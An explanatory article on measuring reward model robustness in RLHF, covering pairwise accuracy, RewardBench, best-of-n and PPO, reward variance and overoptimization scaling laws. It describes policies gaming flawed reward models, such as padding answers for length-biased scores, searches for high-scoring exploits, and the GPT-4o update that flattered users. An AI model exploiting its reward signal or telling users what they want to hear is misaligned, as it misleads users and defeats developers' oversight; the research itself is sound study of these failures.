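# Measuring the robustness of reward models beyond preference accuracy

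## What is a reward model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing the response's quality. Developers of chatbots and other assistants use this score to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses, or to select the highest-scoring of several responses the model writes. In both cases, researchers call the language model that writes the responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

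Reward models score responses during training because people cannot read and grade the millions of responses involved. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often its scores agree with human preferences on examples held back from its training. This test uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps changing what it writes. It moves toward whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Research on the robustness of reward models examines whether the scores still reflect human preferences as the policy changes in this way.

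### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages: fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimize the policy against the reward model. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. To build the reward model, engineers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score.

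Fitting the scores to the comparisons takes a statistical assumption, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))],

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices probable, by minimizing for each pair the loss

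loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human's choice is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. The loss would rise to 1.70 if the two scores were swapped, and would be 0.69 if they were equal.

Adding 100 to both scores changes none of these figures, so only score differences between responses to the same prompt carry information. Each label records only which response won, so training has to estimate the size of the margin, 1.5 in this case, from the whole set of comparisons.

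### Using the scores

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. It needs no training, only more computation each time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy,

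average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.

Three training methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring responses and limits how much the policy changes in each update by clipping. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for the separate value-estimating model that PPO normally uses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses, without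 a separate reward model. The ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original policy then acts as an implicit score.

For best-of-n there is a convenient formula for the distance moved:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

If all possible responses are ranked by score on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws lands at position u with density n·u^(n−1). The log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n over best-of-n draws, the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 5.93 for 1024. For comparison, a policy moves 3.17 nats if it is restricted to a fixed set of responses that it used to produce about 4% of the time.

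The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy grows slowly with n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning can reach a divergence of around 10 nats before true quality starts to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

The formula is an upper bound, though many papers present it as exact. It treats the scale as continuous, as though no single response had noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the bound holds in general. Its counterexample to the formula being exact is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, selection can at most pick the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69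 nats, but the formula already gives 1.84 at n = 16. The paper also shows that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the policy's most likely response. The error is usually negligible for answers several paragraphs long, but it can be large for one-word answers, and a plot that uses the formula will then overstate how much optimization took place.

### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

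Given N held-out comparisons, pairwise accuracy is the share in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / N.

Random scores would reach 50% accuracy. The upper limit is harder to pin down because people disagree about which response is better. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) gave 60–75% as the usual maximum on held-out human preferences when it was written. A reward model at 70% on such data might be mediocre or close to the best that the labels allow, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

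*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Where possible, the label has a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected code or a wrong fact, and on these items a good reward model should in principle be right every time. The core set has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, counts for half as much as each of the others in the overall score, partly because its labels are noisy.

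The Chat Hard section includes pairs written to fool automated judges, for example with a polished response that answers a slightly different question. Lambert and colleagues report that one reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 97.8% on Chat but 50.7% on Chat Hard. It could tell a strong answer from a weak one almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to about chance when surface polish was no longer a clue. Even ArmoRM, the leader at the time with 89.0% overall, scored only 76.8% on Chat Hard.

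*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, sets one correct response against three incorrect ones for most prompts, which lowers the accuracy expected from chance to 25%. It also uses mostly new prompts, gathered from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark and the number of responses in each comparison.

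Whatever the format, plain accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. The margin does affect reinforcement learning with the penalty above, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β but leaves accuracy unchanged. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out, two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore still produce different policies.

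### A reward model that scores length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) described a case in which a reward model's scores diverged from the quality of the answers. They trained the reward model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. The reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 61.5%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against the reward model. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and the average score rose by 0.82.

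To measure how much of that gain came from length, they sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Within buckets, the gain was only 0.02, about 2% of the original 0.82. That figure is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain that remained within buckets rose to 15%. On two other datasets, it was 27% and 53% under standard PPO. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and a varying share on the other datasets.

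They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length, and trained a policy on it. This policy won 56% of comparisons against the starting model, while the policy trained on the real reward model won 58%. Language models acting as simulated annotators judged those comparisons, and they may favour long answers. Such a bias cannot fully explain the result, though, because the length-trained policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens.

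The case shows why the field needs separate terms for two quantities. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model under test, which rose by 0.82 here. The gold signal is whatever an experiment treats as the measure of true quality: human judgment, an answer checker, or a second reward model that the experimenters trust. In the WebGPT experiment, the simulated annotators provided the gold signal, though imperfectly. Both quantities rose, but most of the rise in the proxy had little to do with better answers.

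Overoptimization is the next stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold signal falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard description of the effect. It uses a large reward model as the gold signal and shows that quality improves at first as the policy optimizes the proxy, then peaks and declines. In the length example, answers would become so padded that readers prefer the shorter originals, even as the scores keep rising.

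Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns more of the proxy reward even on new prompts. Training on more prompts would not fix overoptimization, because the proxy reward itself is flawed. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later, after the model began validating almost anything users told it. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards in training. OpenAI's offline benchmarks had looked good and test users had preferred the new version, but some expert testers had said that it felt off.

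### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" to describe at least three properties of a reward model, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A reward model is robust under optimization if the gold signal keeps rising, or at least does not fall, as a policy increases the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues used the phrase "robustness against optimization" in this sense. This robustness depends on the amount and method of optimization. A reward model may be safe for best-of-16 but fail after a long PPO run.

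Stability means that the scores do not change when the text changes in ways that don't affect its quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this for length. They took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to about 477 words without changing the result. A stable reward model should rank the correct answer above an incorrect one equally often in either version. An older model gave the padded answers an advantage, much as the WebGPT model would have. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, erred in the other direction and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. It is no longer generally true that reward models favor long answers, though length still affects their scores.

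Adversarial resistance means that exploits, which are low-quality responses with high scores, are hard to find even for someone deliberately looking for them. The searcher may be a person, an algorithm or another model, and need not stay close to what a normal policy would write. Lambert mentions repeating rare tokens as one way to trigger quirks left over from a reward model's training. A policy trained under a KL penalty might never produce such a string, because the model it starts from almost never does, but an unconstrained search could find one. A reward model can therefore hold up well in ordinary training and still be easy to attack.

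Stability also doesn't guarantee robustness under optimization. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the RewardBench 2 results, and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward to counter any bias toward long responses. The responses became shorter, as intended, so a test of length alone would have counted the correction as a success. But they also became overconfident, and the policy's accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, although its multiple-choice accuracy did not. Neither problem appeared without the penalty.

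Pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not directly measure any of the three properties. Which measurements measure each one, and do any of those measurements predict how good the trained policy will be?

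## Why can an accurate reward model still train a bad policy?

Two reward models can agree with the labels equally often and still produce very different policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) examines how well accuracy predicts the resulting policy.

### Ten reward models, each in turn the gold signal

Wen and colleagues used reward models for both the proxy and the gold signal. They made ten copies of a large preference dataset, flipped a different share of the labels in each, and trained a reward model on each copy, always starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Each model served as gold in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy ranked in the same order as the gold model. The policy, also Llama 3 Instruct, answered 2,733 distinct RewardBench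 prompts. They optimized it against every reward model, once with best-of-1280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

They scored each policy outcome with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = [gold(π_proxy) − gold(π_0)] / [gold(π_gold) − gold(π_0)].

Here gold(π) is the average gold score of a policy's responses, and π_0 is the starting policy. Optimizing π_0 in the same way against the proxy and against the gold model produces π_proxy and π_gold, respectively. Despite the name, a high ratio is good. A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started. The ratio is a computable stand-in for regret, the shortfall from the best achievable policy.

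Accuracy tracked the ratio fairly well, with a Spearman correlation (the agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1) of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. But proxies with nearly equal accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Choosing the most accurate proxy was also an unreliable way to get the best policy. The policy it produced had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, on a scale where always ranking first scores 1 and always ranking second scores 0.5.

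In this design, accuracy measures only agreement between two reward models, so it stays the same when the gold model and the proxy swap roles. The drop ratio can change, because A can be a decent proxy for B while B is a poor proxy for A, so accuracy alone can't determine how good a proxy is.

The exact correlations should be treated with some caution. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a follow-up with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, not 0.61. It rose to 0.67 with a moderate penalty, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Flipped labels are also only one kind of flaw. In a best-of-n test, accuracy predicted the outcome less well among proxies trained on different amounts of data than among proxies built from different base models on the same data.

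### What random error alone would do

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines exactly how much true reward a policy gains.

Take two responses to the same prompt. Their true rewards differ by a normal variable with standard deviation √2·s, and the noise adds a difference with standard deviation √2·e. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the noise difference points the other way and is the larger of the two. Divide each difference by its own standard deviation and plot the pair as a point in a plane. The resulting cloud is equally dense in every direction, so the probability of any wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 2π. The wrong answers fill two opposite wedges, each with angle arctan(e/s). Therefore

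accuracy = 1 − arctan(e/s)/π.

Now take a response that scores c above average. Because score and reward are jointly normal, its expected true reward is only c·s²/(s² + e²) above average, and the rest of the score is lucky noise. Call the fraction s²/(s² + e²) the retained gold share. Substituting the angle from the accuracy formula gives

retained gold share = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

Wen and colleagues left the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically; the formulas here express the same relationship in closed form. Under best-of-n, the drop ratio is the cosine, not its square. This is because noise also widens the spread of the scores, so selection raises the proxy reward further than it could raise the true reward.

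| Accuracy | Noise relative to reward (e/s) | Retained gold share | Drop ratio under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If real errors behaved like this, an accuracy benchmark would be nearly all anyone needed. Overoptimization also could not happen. A higher score would always mean a higher expected reward, so the true reward would never fall, however hard the policy optimized.

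Wen and colleagues did find outliers from the curve under best-of-n. When the gold reward model was trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly dropped as n grew. When it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the score declined noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the clean case. Independent noise can't explain the decline. A real reward model's errors are tied to features of the response, as with the length preference in the WebGPT experiment, and a policy can learn to produce those features.

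### The policy moves away from the tested responses

A reward model usually learns from responses that earlier models wrote, and its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on text the policy has yet to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example. The responses are points in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the initial policy picks points around the centre. The reward model, a network with four hidden units, ranks the initial policy's points accurately. As the policy moves, the reward model quickly becomes less accurate on the policy's current points, and the true reward first rises and then falls. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the region the policy has reached restores its accuracy there, and the policy gets close to the optimum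 in three rounds.

The evidence from language models is less conclusive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies trained with feedback from a language model instead of human annotators. One policy was trained against a reward model fitted to the language model's preferences, and the other received scores directly from the language model during training. Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model had become "stale" as the policy changed. But direct scoring also avoids any errors the reward model made in learning the preferences, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

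In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues show formally that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A reward model with a small average error can still have a large error on a rare response. If a response y makes up a share μ(y) of the data and the model's average absolute error on the data is ε, its error on y alone can be as large as ε/μ(y). With an ε of 0.01, a response that makes up a thousandth of the data could be overrated by 10 points.

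Suppose a reward model's average error is ε, and every possible response makes up at least a share m of the data used to compute that average. Then its error on any one response is at most ε/m. The policy that maximizes the proxy reward would fall short of the best possible gold score by at most 2ε/m, because the proxy could overrate the chosen response by up to ε/m and underrate the best response by up to ε/m. This guarantee is useful with twenty possible responses but worthless for paragraphs of text, where there are so many possible responses that m is practically zero.

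A weaker condition would also help. If training never made any response more than C times as common as it is in the data, the average error on the policy's own responses would be at most C·ε. A KL penalty doesn't enforce this limit, because it restrains the average logarithm of the ratio rather than the largest ratio. It discourages large errors but doesn't rule them out.

### An average treats all errors alike

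Suppose a reward model ranks every response correctly except for one type of exploit, which the starting policy writes once in a thousand responses and which always gets the top score. If the test pairs come from that policy, only about 0.2% of them contain an exploit, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling will return an exploit for 1.6% of prompts, which is easy to miss, but best-of-1024 will return one for 64%. Reinforcement learning could train the policy to write only exploits at a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. OpenAI reported reaching roughly 10 nats in settings like summarization before quality fell.

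However, reinforcement learning may take a long time to find such an exploit. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. They proved that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses hardly change the result of training up to a given time. The threshold for "sufficiently improbable" becomes exponentially stricter as that time increases, so the proof gives little assurance about long runs.

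Their analysis also shows that some ranking errors help. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own adjustable weight, which grows at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's weight therefore grows about 89 times as fast as the best answer's, and the policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre answer. By then the average score is close to 0.8, and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate, but it would avoid the delay and train a better policy sooner.

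They used this idea to build a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error when all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, since such responses generally don't gain probability. To test it, they trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with the average of the other responses to the same prompt. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, which suggests that rare responses were not the main reason for the weak correlations in these runs.

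### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO, GRPO and RLOO learn from the differences between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. Their central quantity is the reward variance: the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy writes to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. For a policy that follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

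constant × (initial reward variance)^(−1/3).

The bound on training time applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The gradient of the objective shrinks along with the variance, and it can't grow back quickly because the higher derivatives shrink too.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For a policy with a separate weight for every response, Razin and colleagues constructed a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. They also constructed one under which the gold reward rises quickly, even though it ranks a single good response first and gets almost every other pair wrong. With 1,000 possible responses, the second reward model would have an accuracy of at most 0.2%.

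Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth from the gold model by shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. This left every ranking intact, so the sixth model's accuracy was 100%, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The gold score rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (about one pass through the training prompts in total), training on an imperfect proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy the gold score levelled off sooner and could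 fall.

After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But there were only six reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve a policy. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with variance dropped to 0.41. In another, where the trained reward models all had similar variance, it was 0.26. The experiments establish that low variance can limit a policy's improvement, but not that variance is a dependable score for ranking reward models.

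Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would not solve the problem. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of responses, and scaling up the scores also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't change the pattern.

Since the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues proved that such cases exist, then trained several policies against four public reward models:

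| Reward model | RewardBench score | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Gold gain, Pythia-1B | Gold gain, Llama-3.2-1B (fine-tuned) | Gold gain, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 80.2% | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 86.0% | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

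RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranked first for the fine-tuned Llama policy but last for the Instruct version of the same model. Some gaps between reward models, such as the one between the top two for Pythia, are within the variation between runs. When the researchers switched to GRPO, the four reward models were too close to separate on the fine-tuned Llama policy. Even so, a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single rank leaves out how its performance depends on the policy being trained.

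### The choice of test pairs

In the same table, RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranks third of the four on RewardBench but first on UltraFeedback, the source of the training prompts. A reward model's accuracy always depends on the prompts and pairs used to measure it, and changing them can reverse a ranking.

Ordering the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained by their accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses nearly reverses their order by accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained only on the policy's own responses ranked 66% of the policy's pairs correctly but only 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained only on UltraFeedback scored 59% and 76%. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the policy's own responses tended to produce policies with rising proxy rewards but disappointing gold scores.

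Wen and colleagues got mixed results from testing reward models on the policy's own responses. When they replaced RewardBench's responses with samples from the starting policy, the correlation with the drop ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO. The two findings are probably compatible, because all ten of their reward models had learned from the same responses and differed only in their labels, so changing the test responses could reveal less. The quality of the two responses in each pair mattered more than which model had written them, and having more than two responses per prompt also helped.

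The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts the policy's results. Under best-of-n, the drop ratio on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, even though the subjects matched. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others.

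In one case, the more accurate of two reward models produced the worse policy. Lee and colleagues generated two sets of AI preference labels for summaries, one with a brief prompt and one with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The reward model trained on the first set agreed with 77.9% of held-out human preferences, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the second. After reinforcement learning, human raters preferred the second policy's summaries to the first's 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. With only two policies compared, this shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

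A similar result appeared on the task of giving harmless replies. Their reward model trained on human labels had an accuracy of 72.1%, against 69.7% for the one trained on AI labels. Yet raters judged only 76% of replies harmless from the policy trained with the human-label model, against 88% from the policy trained with the AI-label model. The test set consisted of human preferences from the same source as the human training labels, which gave the human-label model an advantage on the test that may have had little to do with its value in training.

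### Where accuracy remains useful

Accuracy is still useful. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever its reward variance, because it picks the same response from any set of candidates as the gold signal would. In their reinforcement learning experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence, meaning they had to change less for the same improvement.

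Poor accuracy also harms training. For every policy in the table, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance of the four public reward models and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it produced the smallest gold reward gains for two of the three policies. High reward variance speeds up learning, but what the policy learns still depends on whether the rewards are accurate.

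Wen and colleagues found a positive trend outside their synthetic setup too. They used public reward models to pick the best of 32 responses from Llama 3 Instruct. The responses picked by reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to get better marks from a GPT-4o judge, although results again varied among models with similar accuracy.

Accuracy seems to work best as a filter for bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against reward models with a range of RewardBench 2 scores. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. This held only when the reward model shared the policy's base model and was trained on the same kinds of prompts used in PPO. Otherwise, results dropped significantly, and with a different base model, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to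 improve the policy.

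## How does a stress test against a gold reward model work?

A more direct way to test a reward model is to optimize a policy against it and measure how the quality of the policy's responses changes. The main obstacle is the number of human judgments required. An overoptimization curve needs precise averages at many levels of optimization, and human judgments are slow and noisy. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges, and most later stress tests follow their procedure.

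### The original procedure

Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in five steps:

1. Have a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. Score both responses with the gold model and label the higher-scoring one as chosen.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
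4. Optimize the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO.
5. Score the optimized policy's responses with the gold model, and plot the average against the square root of the KL divergence.

The second step produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

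The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a description of a tornado (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 a description of a pothole (0.55).

### The two fitted curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the gold score:

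best-of-n: gold(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. The researchers found the formulas by trying alternatives rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, or how fast the gold score rises before the proxy's errors matter much. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, so β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β), where d = α/(2β) and the slope is zero. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain would be gone at 25 nats, which would take best-of-n about 200 billion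 samples per prompt.

In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold score at one nat, because log 1 = 0. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The exponential makes the peak's location very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a peak extrapolated from early training is unreliable. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start.

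Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses. Independent noise in the proxy would only lower α. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, put this on a firmer footing for small amounts of optimization. They considered an idealized policy that earns the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence. Its gold gain is approximately Ad + Bd², which is the best-of-n formula with α = A and β = −B, and

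A = √2 · E[JZ]

B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) · E[JZ] · E[Z³].

Here J is a response's gold score minus the average, Z is its proxy score rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and E denotes an average over the starting policy's responses. If the gold scores have a variance of 1, A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold. The first term of B is negative when responses with extreme proxy scores tend to be worse than average. The correlation doesn't measure this tendency. The second term corrects for skewed proxy scores.

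Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Together, the two coefficients predicted the gain on held-out items better than A alone. But they tested divergences only up to 0.1 nats, about half that of best-of-2, so the method forecasts the start of a curve but not its peak.

The measured points matter more than the exact formulas fitted to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4-judged win rates as the gold signal. The quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n fitted about equally well. The gold score also doesn't always rise and then fall when the proxy is flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed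 by improvement as other possibilities.

### What changed the curves

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy's parameter count increased, and the decline was roughly logarithmic. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, so the proxies differed only in β.

More training data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance, and even at 2,000 the validation loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially better gold score. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust under best-of-1000, whatever their size. All these proxies were trained from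 the same gold model and belonged to the same model family, which may explain why a test on fixed pairs was more informative here than in other studies.

A 6-billion-parameter policy improved its gold score less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy did, because it started out better. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

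The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also predicts a benefit from retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

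k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds, but this supports only the direction of the prediction.

### Tests on other models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used much larger gold models.

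| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Policy | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 | 3M–3B, GPT-3 | 1.2B and 6B, GPT-3 | Best-of-n up to 60,000; PPO |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 7M–1.3B, Pythia | 1.4B, Pythia | Best-of-n up to 12,500; PPO |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama | 0.6B–4B, Qwen3 | 4B, Qwen3 | Best-of-n up to 8,192 |
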